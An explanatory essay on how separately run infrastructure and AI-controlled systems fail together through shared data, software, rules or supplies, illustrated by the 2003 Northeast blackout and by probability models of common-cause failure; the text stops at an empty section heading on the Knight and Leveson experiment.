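# How AI and infrastructure systems that never communicate can fail together

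## How systems that never communicate can fail together

Power grids, water networks, telephone systems and data centers mostly have different owners, who build and run them separately and increasingly leave moment-to-moment control to software. These systems can fail at the same time even if they never communicate, because they may share a data feed, a piece of software, a rule for responding to problems, or a supply of electricity or computing. Engineers studied such joint failures long before the current wave of AI, but AI makes the subject more important because many operators may come to rely on the same few models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists shared models and shared infrastructure as conditions under which failures may become correlated, but it raises this only as a possibility and includes no measurements.

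In an invented example, ten towns in one region each own an electric pump that lifts drinking water into a tower. Each pump has its own controller, made by a different firm. The controllers are not connected to one another, but all ten read the same weather feed because demand for water depends on the weather. Each controller fills its tower overnight before a hot day, but leaves it half full before a cool, wet one to save electricity. One evening, a fault at the forecasting service changes the next day's forecast from 35°C to 15°C, and all ten pumps stay idle overnight. The next afternoon, in the heat, the towers run low within a few hours of each other and the taps on the higher streets go dry. An engineer who inspected each pump separately would find no defect, because every controller responded correctly to the forecast it received.

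Each controller has a *dependency* on the forecasting service, meaning that it needs something the service supplies. Dependencies can involve power, data or computing, for example. An *interdependency* is a dependency that runs in both directions, directly or through other systems. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, while power stations need water for steam and cooling, as Gillette, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, treat an interdependency as two one-way dependencies and say that understanding it requires analyzing each direction. This is sensible because two-way links may be rarer than the term's popularity suggests. According to CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, authors often use the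 two terms as synonyms, and mutual dependency seldom occurs. The ten pumps have no interdependency because no town needs anything from another.

A *hidden dependency* is one that the operators of the affected systems do not know of or have not recorded. It often lies one step further back than they look. Lewis and Petit distinguish a first-order dependency, on a direct supplier, from a second-order dependency, on something that supplier needs. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives the example of electricity that powers a communications system, which in turn serves a water system. A water engineer may deal with the telephone company every week and not know which substation powers its exchange. In the invented region, a town that paid for a second weather feed as a precaution may not know that both vendors resell one forecasting center's output. According to *System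 and Sector Interdependencies*, a chapter in a handbook on homeland security, a US presidential commission concluded in the 1990s that technical complexity could hide such links until a major failure.

*Coupling* is how much the failure of one system raises the chance that another fails in the same period. Two pumps that don't affect each other are still coupled if learning that one stood idle last night makes it more likely that the other did too. Reserves weaken coupling. Gillette and colleagues contrast electric pumps, which a power loss affects immediately, with a treatment plant that keeps a large stock of chlorine and so may not be affected by a short interruption in deliveries. They also argue that deregulation, privatization and mergers removed much of the spare capacity that used to absorb shocks.

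### Kinds of link and kinds of failure

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds. Lewis and Petit describe this scheme as still the most widely used in homeland security. Two infrastructures are *physically* interdependent if each needs the other's material output, as when a railway and a coal-fired power station supply each other. A *cyber* interdependency means that an infrastructure's state depends on information sent through communication networks, as with the computerized control systems of power grids and rail freight. Infrastructures are *geographically* interdependent if one local event can change the state of all of them. The paper's example is a power line and a fiber-optic cable that hang under the same bridge. *Logical* interdependency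 covers every other mechanism. For example, cheap gasoline leads vacationers to crowd the highways, so the oil industry affects road traffic through human decisions alone.

The bridge example fits awkwardly with the rest. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly themselves note that the state of one of these infrastructures does not influence the state of the other, and that only damage to the bridge would affect both. They can still call the pair interdependent because their definition, which CIPedia quotes, includes infrastructures whose states are merely correlated. According to CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency*, Nieuwenhuijs, Luiijf and Klaver argued in 2008 that geographic dependency does not exist and that events described that way are common-cause failures. Their argument is sound if dependency means that one system needs something another supplies, because the cable needs nothing from the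 power line. The ten pumps likewise need nothing from one another, but they share a weather feed as the cable and the power line share the bridge.

Analysts have tended to neglect logical dependencies. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that dependency assessments rarely include them and that the category has become a catch-all for "human factors". They are neglected because they are hard to trace and isolate. An analyst can trace a pipe or a data line on a map, but a logical link may run through budgets, staffing, regulations or market prices, and these also shape the physical, cyber and geographic links. The gap matters for automated systems because two utilities that run the same control rule may share no pipe, cable or bridge for an analyst to find. Even the logical category covers their case only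 loosely, since its definition requires the state of each utility to depend on the state of the other.

The 2001 framework also distinguishes three types of failure. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail because of one cause that reaches each of them separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes these as multiple failures "from shared root causes". In a *cascading failure*, or *cascade*, one failure changes conditions so that other systems fail. In an *escalating failure*, one disruption makes a separate disruption worse. Gillette and colleagues give the example of a broken water pipeline that takes longer to repair because a transport failure keeps the crew and spare parts from reaching it.

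Sources define "cascade" and "common cause failure" differently. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly used "cascade" for a failure that spreads from one infrastructure to another. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, uses it for the uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another, according to CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*. Both are cascades in the broader sense. The difference over "common cause failure" matters more. In CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure*, the glossary's own definition for infrastructures limits the term to one area and one time frame, as when a hurricane blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines. The IAEA definition on the same page has no such limit. Software is a good reason to prefer the IAEA definition, since a faulty feed or update can reach pumps on three continents.

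### Telling a common cause from a cascade

Suppose pumps 3 and 7 stop within the same hour. Both controllers may have read the same faulty data feed. Pump 3 may have stopped first, causing a pressure surge that burst a main and flooded the cable to pump 7. Or two old bearings may have happened to wear out on the same day. Each explanation fits, so the timing alone proves neither that the failures had a common cause nor that one caused the other.

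To tell these cases apart, an investigator can ask whether pump 7 would have stopped if pump 3 had kept running. If the flooded cable stopped pump 7, it would have kept running. If the feed stopped it, it would still have stopped, but a correct feed would have kept it going. If a worn bearing stopped it, it would have stopped regardless of pump 3 or the feed. The investigator needs logs with reliable clocks and a record of what each controller received, because failures some hours apart can also share a cause, since a large tower takes longer to drain than a small one.

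Whether a failure is common-cause or cascading also depends on which systems researchers count. If a power line fails and ten pumps stop, researchers who count only the pumps would correctly classify the outage as a common-cause failure, while those who also count the line would correctly classify it as a cascade from the line to each pump.

### Four routes to a joint failure

The weather feed is a *shared data source*, meaning one feed, file, signal or dataset on which several separately run systems act. Systems that share a data source can fail together even if their programs are different and free of bugs. A spare controller in each town would not have helped, because it would have read the same number. The towns lacked a second, independent source of information, such as a forecast from another center or a rooftop thermometer that would have shown by morning that the forecast was wrong.

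Systems that use *the same software or model* can fail together even when their data is correct, because the processing is wrong. Suppose every town has its own accurate forecast, but all ten buy the same controller, whose manufacturer fitted its demand model to records that contain no heat wave on a public holiday. On the first such day, the model predicts half the true demand, and the ten towers run low again. A flaw like this can have no effect until a particular condition triggers it, so years of good service are little evidence that it is absent. If the trigger is a date, a regional heat wave or an automatic update, it occurs for every town at the same time. With AI, even towns that buy from different suppliers may get models that err on the same cases, for instance because the suppliers trained them on much the same data.

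Systems can also fail together by applying the same rule to the same physical signal, even without a common feed or supplier. Suppose ten different firms built the ten controllers, and each programmed its product to stop the motor when the supply voltage falls below 85 percent of normal, because low voltage can make a motor draw more current and overheat. Lightning strikes a transmission line a hundred kilometers away, and the voltage dips across the region for a tenth of a second. Each controller correctly measures the dip with its own instrument and stops its pump, as its maker intended. The rule is prudent for any single town and causes trouble only because all ten pumps stop at once. These controllers lack *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected to the grid during a short disturbance of voltage or frequency.

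*A shared supply of power or computing* is the most familiar cause of joint failure. Ten controllers that run in one cloud data center stop when the data center does, even if their software and data differ. It is hard to know how far back to trace these supplies. Two towns may rent from different cloud companies whose data centers draw on one substation, and the backup generators at both sites may wait for diesel from one depot. Lewis and Petit write that generators, stored fuel and priority for refueling are not enough to prepare for a power outage. Operators also need regional coordination and an agreed order of restoration.

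### When the joint reaction changes the shared environment

So far the false forecast has harmed only the ten towns that use it, but an emergency rule and a shared power line can spread the harm. When a town's water tower falls below one-fifth full, its controller starts the pump at full power. One power line serves the whole region. Each pump draws 0.4 megawatts (MW), and on a normal afternoon about three of the ten run at any moment, drawing 1.2 MW in total. Houses, a clinic and an eleventh town's pump draw another 2 MW, so the line carries 3.2 MW. A *protective relay*, a device that disconnects a line or machine when its own local measurements cross a set limit, opens the circuit at 5 MW.

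The false forecast left all ten towers half full, so on the hot afternoon they drop to one-fifth full at nearly the same time, and all ten pumps start. The pumps draw 4 MW and everything else draws 2 MW, so the relay opens. This cuts power to the ten pumps, the clinic, and the pump in the eleventh town, whose controller never used the feed and had filled its tower overnight.

Until the towers ran low, this was a common-cause failure, because one false number had reached ten controllers separately. It became a cascade when the ten pumps, still exchanging no messages, started together and overloaded a line that other systems also needed. The line can carry seven pumps at once (4.8 MW) but not eight (5.2 MW). An engineer who sized it for seven had assumed, perhaps without writing it down, that ten independent towns would never all pump together. Restoring power is awkward because the towers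 are still low when a technician recloses the circuit, so all ten pumps start again and the relay reopens. The eleventh town has a full tower and may keep its taps running for a day, much as a stock of chlorine carries a treatment plant through a missed delivery.

### How a power grid shows its balance

Many of the real cases involve power grids. Wires store almost no energy, so generators, with some help from batteries and other storage, have to supply, second by second, what customers consume plus what the lines lose as heat.

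*Frequency* shows whether electricity supply and demand match. Conventional generators spin in step with the grid's alternating current, which nominally completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When consumption exceeds generation, the grid draws the difference from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls throughout the interconnected grid. Suddenly losing a large amount of demand also disturbs the grid, because the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

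*Voltage* is more local. It depends on how heavily nearby lines are loaded and on the supply of *reactive power*, the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields but does no net work. A short circuit sharply lowers the voltage nearby until a breaker isolates the fault. A shortage of reactive power can lower voltage more gradually.

Current divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties, and operators can steer only part of it. When one line goes out of service, its load shifts at once onto the others, and if that overloads a second line, it may disconnect too. Protective relays carry out these disconnections. In the basic design, a relay acts within a fraction of a second on the current, voltage or frequency at its own location, without instruction from a control room. This speed protects lines and transformers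 from damage, but because the relay uses only its local reading, it may disconnect a line that the rest of the grid needs.

Operators work more slowly and at a distance. They rely on telemetry, the measurements that instruments in substations send to the control room every few seconds. Software called a *state estimator* uses these incomplete and noisy measurements to compute a consistent picture of the power grid's present condition, and other programs use that picture to test what would happen if the next line or generator failed. If the telemetry stops or the software stalls, the screens can keep showing old, reassuring data while lines trip. Control-room problems and line failures occurred together in the 2003 Northeast blackout, which affected an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

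## The 2003 Northeast blackout, step by step

On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the affected area had 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

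The blackout began on lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, an organization that monitors the grid across several utilities' territories. PJM, another coordinator, did the same for two neighboring utilities, American Electric Power (AEP) and Dayton Power and Light. FirstEnergy's main lines ran at 345 kilovolts (kV), and a denser network of lines ran at 138 kV. A line "trips" when its protective relays disconnect it.

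Three sequences of events overlapped that afternoon. The times below, in Eastern Daylight Time, come from the final report.

| Time | MISO's monitoring | FirstEnergy's computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | State estimator stops giving usable results | | |
| 13:31 | | | Eastlake 5, a generator near Cleveland, trips |
| 14:02 | | | Stuart-Atlanta line trips in southern Ohio |
| 14:14 | | Last valid alarm | |
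| 14:54 | | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | | Harding-Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:32 | | | Hanna-Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis succeeds in a manual run | | Star-South Canton line trips for good |
| 15:42 | | Operator reports that the displays are not updating | |
| 16:04 | Automatic operation resumes | | |
| 16:05:57 | | | Sammis-Star line trips and the wide cascade begins |
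| 16:13 | | | Cascade essentially over |

### MISO's state estimator stops working

Besides measurements, a state estimator needs a model that records which lines are in service. In the usual method, the software searches for the set of voltages *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the model implies for that measurement if the voltages are *x*, and σᵢ is the typical error of the instrument. If the sum is large for every choice of voltages, the estimator has no acceptable solution. This can happen when the model has the wrong status for a single line. Suppose two identical lines supply a city that uses 600 MW, and one has tripped. The meter on the remaining line reads 600 MW, but a model with both lines in service implies 300 MW on each, and no choice of voltages reconciles the two figures.

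MISO had this problem twice in one afternoon. At 12:12 a 230-kV line belonging to the utility Cinergy went out of service. MISO had not yet set up the automatic link between the line's status and the estimator, so the model still showed the line in service, and at 12:15 the estimator produced a result outside the acceptable error. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

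Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart-Atlanta line had hit a tree and tripped at 14:02. It was in Dayton Power and Light's territory, under PJM's supervision, and MISO's estimator received no automatic report of its status. By 15:08 a MISO engineer had worked out which line was causing the mismatch, removed it from the model and obtained a valid solution. He told the control room operators, who checked their outage schedule and wrongly assured him that the line was in service. He put it back into the model, and the estimator failed again. A call to PJM at about 15:29 confirmed that the line was out of service.

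In the investigators' simulations, the loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area, either at the time or later. It contributed to the blackout only because MISO lacked one piece of data about the line, without which the estimator could not solve for the region as a whole.

Without the estimator's solution, MISO also could not run *contingency analysis*, which tests what the next failure would do. MISO had another tool that monitored selected groups of lines, but it took outage information from a shared database called the System Data Exchange. Utilities had no deadline for reporting outages to this database, and some updated it once a day. As a result, the tool still treated Harding-Chamberlin as available after the line tripped at 15:05. This was arguably a worse failure than the estimator's, because the estimator gave an obvious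 error while the second tool kept producing plausible results from outdated data. With current data, the second tool would have flagged a potential overload as early as 15:10, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

NERC concluded that working tools would have let MISO warn FirstEnergy in time to act. They would certainly have made a timely response more likely, but the Hanna-Juniper line tripped only 26 minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin line. FirstEnergy's operators were also already dismissing warnings from elsewhere because their own screens showed no sign of trouble.

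### FirstEnergy's alarms fail silently

Operators cannot watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to tell them when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. FirstEnergy's alarms came from its *energy management system*, the computer system it used to monitor and control its grid. At 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new events piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The control room received no warning of this because FirstEnergy had no alert for a failure of the alarm program.

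The server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, and its software moved automatically to a backup. A backup protects against a broken machine, but here the fault was in the condition of the program. The stalled program moved to the backup intact, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the normal one to three. Several paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a straight line at the last valid reading.

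Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The startup checks showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. They discussed shutting down and restarting the entire system, but decided against it because that would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious. A full restart early the next morning cleared the fault.

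The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that during this time FirstEnergy's system generally continued to collect valid measurements and send them to MISO and AEP. If the operators had known the alarms were dead, they could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly. Instead, they took the absence of alarms as evidence that the lines were in service. NERC points out that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed during the same period, so the silence was a clue. A periodic test message might have exposed the fault within minutes.

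Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, took about eight weeks to find the bug. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), it was a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Suppose two programs each have to add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. In FirstEnergy's system, a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the engineers could reproduce it only by adding delays to the code.

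More than 100 utilities used the same GE product, and GE sent all of them a patch. Yet The Register reported no other case of the flaw appearing, and a GE manager said the software had run for over three million hours without triggering it. So shared software does not by itself make failures simultaneous. An unusual coincidence of events on one utility's equipment triggered this flaw, whereas a trigger such as a date would reach every user at once.

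The manager doubted that more testing would have found the bug. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were neglecting a large body of research on building reliable software. Both may be right, since tests can easily miss a bug that depends on a window of a few milliseconds, while a stricter design could prevent two processes from writing to the same place. Even with better testing and design, the system would still need a way to detect a stalled alarm program, because the program could stall for other reasons.

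MISO's estimator and FirstEnergy's alarms therefore failed for unrelated technical reasons, but they were out of action together for much of the period from 14:14 to 16:04, partly because each failure went unnoticed for so long. MISO's analyst fixed a line status and FirstEnergy's staff restarted a server, and both assumed that everything else was working again.

### Lines hit trees and overload their neighbors

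FirstEnergy's grid was already under some strain because the 597 MW Eastlake 5 generating unit had tripped at 13:31, and the utility had to import more power to replace it. The grid could still withstand the loss of any one major element until 15:05, when the Harding-Chamberlin line touched a tree. The Hanna-Juniper line did the same at 15:32. The Star-South Canton line had already touched a tree and reconnected more than once, and it disconnected for good at 15:41.

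None of these lines was above its emergency rating. Harding-Chamberlin was carrying 44 percent of that rating, Hanna-Juniper 88 percent and Star-South Canton 93 percent. Power lines sag as they heat up, but the Task Force attributed all three failures to trees that had grown into the space the lines needed. A tree-trimming crew working three spans away saw Hanna-Juniper fail. FirstEnergy cleared its routes on a five-year cycle, consistent with industry practice.

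NERC called these trips "common mode failures" because neglected tree trimming had exposed all three lines, and it considered it extremely unlikely that they had tripped within about half an hour of each other by chance. The failures also partly cascaded, because when Harding-Chamberlin tripped, its load moved onto other lines, especially Hanna-Juniper, which heated and sagged further. The trees may have been tall enough to cause a fault anyway, but the extra load probably affected the timing.

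With three 345-kV lines out of service, the 138-kV network had to carry more of the power for Cleveland and Akron. Its lines began sagging into objects below them at 15:39, and 16 eventually failed. The failures cut off about 600 MW of demand in and around Akron. At 15:41, the lights flickered in FirstEnergy's control center as it switched to emergency power.

By then, probably only a large, deliberate cut in demand could have prevented the wider blackout. The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57 would have been enough. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to disconnect customers when voltage fell, and it could disconnect few of them remotely. Its operators never ordered a cut because for most of the afternoon they did not know they needed one.

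### Relays mistake overload for a short circuit

Sammis-Star, a 345-kV line carrying more than 120 percent of its rating, tripped at 16:05:57. It had not touched a tree, and there was no short circuit. Its relay disconnected it because of a measurement called *apparent impedance*, which is the voltage at the relay divided by the current:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply. Z is lower when the fault is nearer, which lets one relay cover several distances. Its first zone covers about 80 percent of the line and acts immediately. The second covers the whole line and a little beyond, normally acting after a short delay. *Zone 3* reaches well past the end of the line and waits one or two seconds, so that it acts as a backup if equipment closer to the fault fails.

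Because zone 3 reaches so far, a relay can trip on an overloaded line that has no fault. The following example uses invented voltages and currents and ignores the phase angle, which a real relay also takes into account. If a relay is set to trip below 88 ohms, a line at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes stays connected because Z is 200 ohms. A nearby short circuit might produce 60,000 volts and 6,000 amperes, or 10 ohms, and the relay should trip. But a heavily overloaded line might have 180,000 volts and 2,200 amperes, or about 82 ohms, and the relay would trip even though there is no fault. Relays on some lines in Michigan were actually set to 88 ohms. After the blackout, the company that maintained them lowered the setting to 55 ohms, at which the overloaded line in this example would have stayed connected.

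Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another 13 important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped in the same way, making 14 with Sammis-Star. Several of the Michigan relays were nominally zone 2, but engineers had set them to reach about as far as zone 3 relays and to trip with no deliberate delay. Each relay worked according to its settings, but every disconnection pushed power onto other lines, where similar relays registered the resulting overload as a distant fault.

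The Task Force called these relays "the common mode of failure that accelerated the geographic spread of the cascade". They could spread the failure without communicating because they all applied the same rule to local measurements on a shared grid. Large data centers pose a similar problem when they disconnect together during a voltage dip.

The relays did not start the blackout. If they had left the overloaded lines connected, the lines might have held for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, though the investigators warned that no model could predict the delay exactly. One 138-kV line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The investigators thought a slower decline could have given operators or automatic equipment time to disconnect some customers. Automatic equipment seems more likely to have done so, because FirstEnergy's operators had made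 little use of the previous hour.

By 16:10:38 the line trips had cut the main routes into Detroit and Cleveland from the west and south. At 16:10:38.6 another long-reach relay disconnected the last 345-kV link between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania. Power then surged around the other side of Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan reached 3,700 MW. Seven seconds later, most of the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The separated area generated too little power to meet its demand and soon broke into smaller electrical islands.

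At least 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down, about 84 percent of them after the islands had formed. Most were responding to conditions on the grid rather than to faults inside the plants. Automatic equipment was meanwhile disconnecting customers to match demand to supply, cutting demand by 10,648 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario. But many generator owners had not coordinated their protection with this equipment. Some units shut down before the cuts in demand could take effect, which made the shortage worse. Some owners had also set their relays to trip as soon as voltage fell to 90 percent of normal, although the investigators saw no reason for a threshold above 80 percent.

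Relays also helped stop the blackout from spreading. They disconnected two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York early, which helped shield the grid to the south and west from the power swings. Most of New England kept its power because it separated with generation and demand nearly in balance. Québec's links to its neighbors used direct current, which does not pass on frequency disturbances in the same way, and its grid suffered little damage. Making all relays less sensitive could therefore have exposed equipment to damage and let the disturbance travel farther. It is difficult to choose settings that suit both the individual line and the wider grid.

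### Popular explanations

At 14:02, the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio tripped. The line did not belong to FirstEnergy, whose alarms worked for another 12 minutes and which did not lose a 345-kV line for good until 15:05. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel, 2008) seems to merge these two events, describing a line in northern Ohio that touched trees shortly after 2 p.m. while FirstEnergy's alarm system failed to report it. The difference matters because the 14:02 trip did its harm through MISO's estimator, which was entirely separate from FirstEnergy's alarms.

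Another early suspect was Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading three days before. The Register explained that the GE system did not run on Windows, so it could not have caught the worm. The official investigators found no link between the blackout and any malicious activity.

No single corrupted data source misled everyone. The closest case was the System Data Exchange, the shared outage database, which other organizations in the eastern grid also relied on for some operating decisions. Its information was late and incomplete rather than corrupt, and it played no part in FirstEnergy's alarm failure. Organizations also had some conflicting information without noticing. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis-Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. When PJM called at 15:56 to say the line was over its emergency limit, FirstEnergy could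 not confirm it.

The organizations often talked to one another. AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a trip on the Star-South Canton line and again at 15:19, when FirstEnergy's operator said he had received no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's staff briefly dismissed their own correct evidence as a "fluke". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 to report disturbances, with mounting concern. The tree-trimming crew reported what it had seen at Hanna-Juniper but named the wrong line, which added to the confusion. FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared these clues with each other. One worked across the hall from the rest, and the control room had no wall map of the grid, where they might have noticed the pattern.

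For this reason, the blackout is only partly an example of systems failing together without communicating. The relays fit that description well. But people in the control rooms had a second source of information that could have corrected their computers, and it didn't help because they trusted the computers more when the two disagreed.

### Official causes and mandatory standards

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force named four groups of causes for the events in Ohio:

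1. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand the weaknesses of the local grid, especially its voltage problems.
2. FirstEnergy did not recognize that conditions were deteriorating.
3. FirstEnergy did not keep trees clear of its lines.
4. The reliability coordinators did not give effective diagnostic support in real time.

NERC listed only three groups of causes and left out the voltage problems, because it counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. FirstEnergy was running its system with dangerously low reserves of reactive power. Losing the Perry nuclear plant might have caused a voltage collapse that day, but Perry stayed connected until the cascade. NERC therefore treated the low reserves as a serious deficiency that had not caused this blackout. The Task Force agreed that voltage collapse did not cause the cascade, but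 still listed inadequate planning and voltage management first. NERC's test is better for reconstructing what happened that afternoon, but the Task Force's broader list is more useful for preventing the next blackout, which may begin differently.

Both investigations blamed organizations rather than trees or software. BTW Media's *2003 northeast blackout control room alarm grid operations accountability* likewise objects that the account that blames software describes a real event but gets the causes wrong. The objection is fair, but the failed alarms still mattered a great deal, because several opportunities to limit the damage depended on FirstEnergy's operators knowing which lines they had lost.

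In 2003 NERC was still a voluntary body with no power to enforce its reliability standards. It identified seven violations connected with the blackout. These included FirstEnergy's failure to return its grid to a safe condition after losing Harding-Chamberlin and MISO's use of outdated information for live operations. Several causes closely resembled those of earlier blackouts, and the industry had not fully carried out the recommendations investigators made after those events.

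The first of the final report's 46 recommendations was therefore to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them. The investigators also called for better monitoring tools, enforceable rules on tree clearance, faster reporting of unplanned outages and a review of zone 3 relays and other protective equipment. They wanted legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines, so that fear of liability would not delay them.

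Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later made reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, according to BTW Media. A FirstEnergy spokesman told the trade publication CRN that the company had installed GE's fixes and moved up its plans to replace the alarm system (*Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*). FirstEnergy also developed a way to disconnect customers quickly. BTW Media notes that the public record contains no current data on the alarms' condition and no results from tests of the backup servers, so outsiders cannot tell whether these repairs would work under similar stress.

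## The probability of failing together

Two failures are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. An engineer can multiply their separate probabilities to find the chance that both happen only if the failures are independent. Separate ownership does not guarantee this, because a heat wave, for example, can make pumps with different owners all more likely to stop.

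### Ten controllers and one shared cause

Suppose each of ten pump controllers fails on a given day with probability 0.01, or about once in a hundred days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

At that rate, nobody would expect it to happen even once in the age of the universe.

Now suppose 5 percent of each controller's failure probability comes from a cause that stops all ten at once, such as a fault in a shared weather feed. The *beta-factor model*, a standard tool in nuclear safety, splits each component's failure probability *p* into a shared part, β*p*, and an individual part, (1 − β)*p*. With β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the individual part is 0.0095. All ten controllers then fail together with a probability of about 0.0005, or once in 2,000 days (roughly five and a half years).

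Each controller is still as reliable as before, so no town would notice a difference in its own records. The chance that at least one of the ten fails on a given day drops from 9.6 to 9.2 percent, because some failures that would have happened on separate days now happen on the same day.

A shared cause also limits the value of spares. If one town installs several of these controllers and loses water only when all of them fail, the probability of losing water is about 0.00059 with two controllers and about 0.0005 with three, and adding more barely reduces it. Zio (2025) gives a similar example in a lecture on dependent failures. Fifteen independent components that each fail with probability 0.2 would all fail together less than once in 10¹⁰ trials. But if they all need one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the system cannot be more reliable than that supply, and components after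 about the eighth add almost no reliability.

The beta-factor model is deliberately crude. It assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to the *Beta Factor Model* page of PTC's software manual. Real causes often affect only some of the components, as when a bad update stops only the six controllers that install updates overnight. The alpha-factor model has separate parameters for events that involve two components, three components and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes it as one of the most widely adopted models. Neither model describes how a failure cascades from one system to the next, which requires a model of the network.

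### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

The beta-factor model starts from a shared cause that engineers already suspect. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers shared nothing except the task. The paper is about *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a voter accepts the majority answer.

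Their argument depends on how difficult each input is. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input *x*. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². In operation, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If *p* is the average of θ, which is also the failure probability of a single program, then

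P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

Two separately written programs that each fail with probability *p* would fail together with probability *p*² if their failures were independent. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds to this probability, and it is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider equal difficulty so unlikely in real problems that they expect separately written programs always to fail together more often than independence predicts.

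Two programs can fail together much more often than independence would imply. Suppose each program fails half the time, independently of the other, on the same 1 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be one of that 1 percent, so the second program has an even chance of failing too. The second program is still worth having, because both fail together only half as often as a single program fails.

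Majority voting can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that at least two programs in a group of three will fail on it 64.8 percent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, generalizes an earlier model of hardware in which the operating environment replaces the input. Ten pumps from ten makers may share no parts, but if hot days are hard on all of them, their failures will cluster on hot days.

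Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Methods A and B then have their own difficulty functions, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = *p*ᴀ*p*ʙ + Cov(θᴀ, θʙ)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1 percent of hard inputs. If half of these are the same, the chance of a joint failure falls from 100 times what it would be under independence to 50 times. If none are the same, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

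A water utility might try to achieve this by pairing a controller that uses forecasts with one that responds only to the level in the tower. But it could not assume that the covariance was negative. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify that assumption in a real application. They also point out that a method very different from the first may produce worse programs, and the loss of reliability can outweigh the benefit of the difference.

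### The Knight and Leveson experiment

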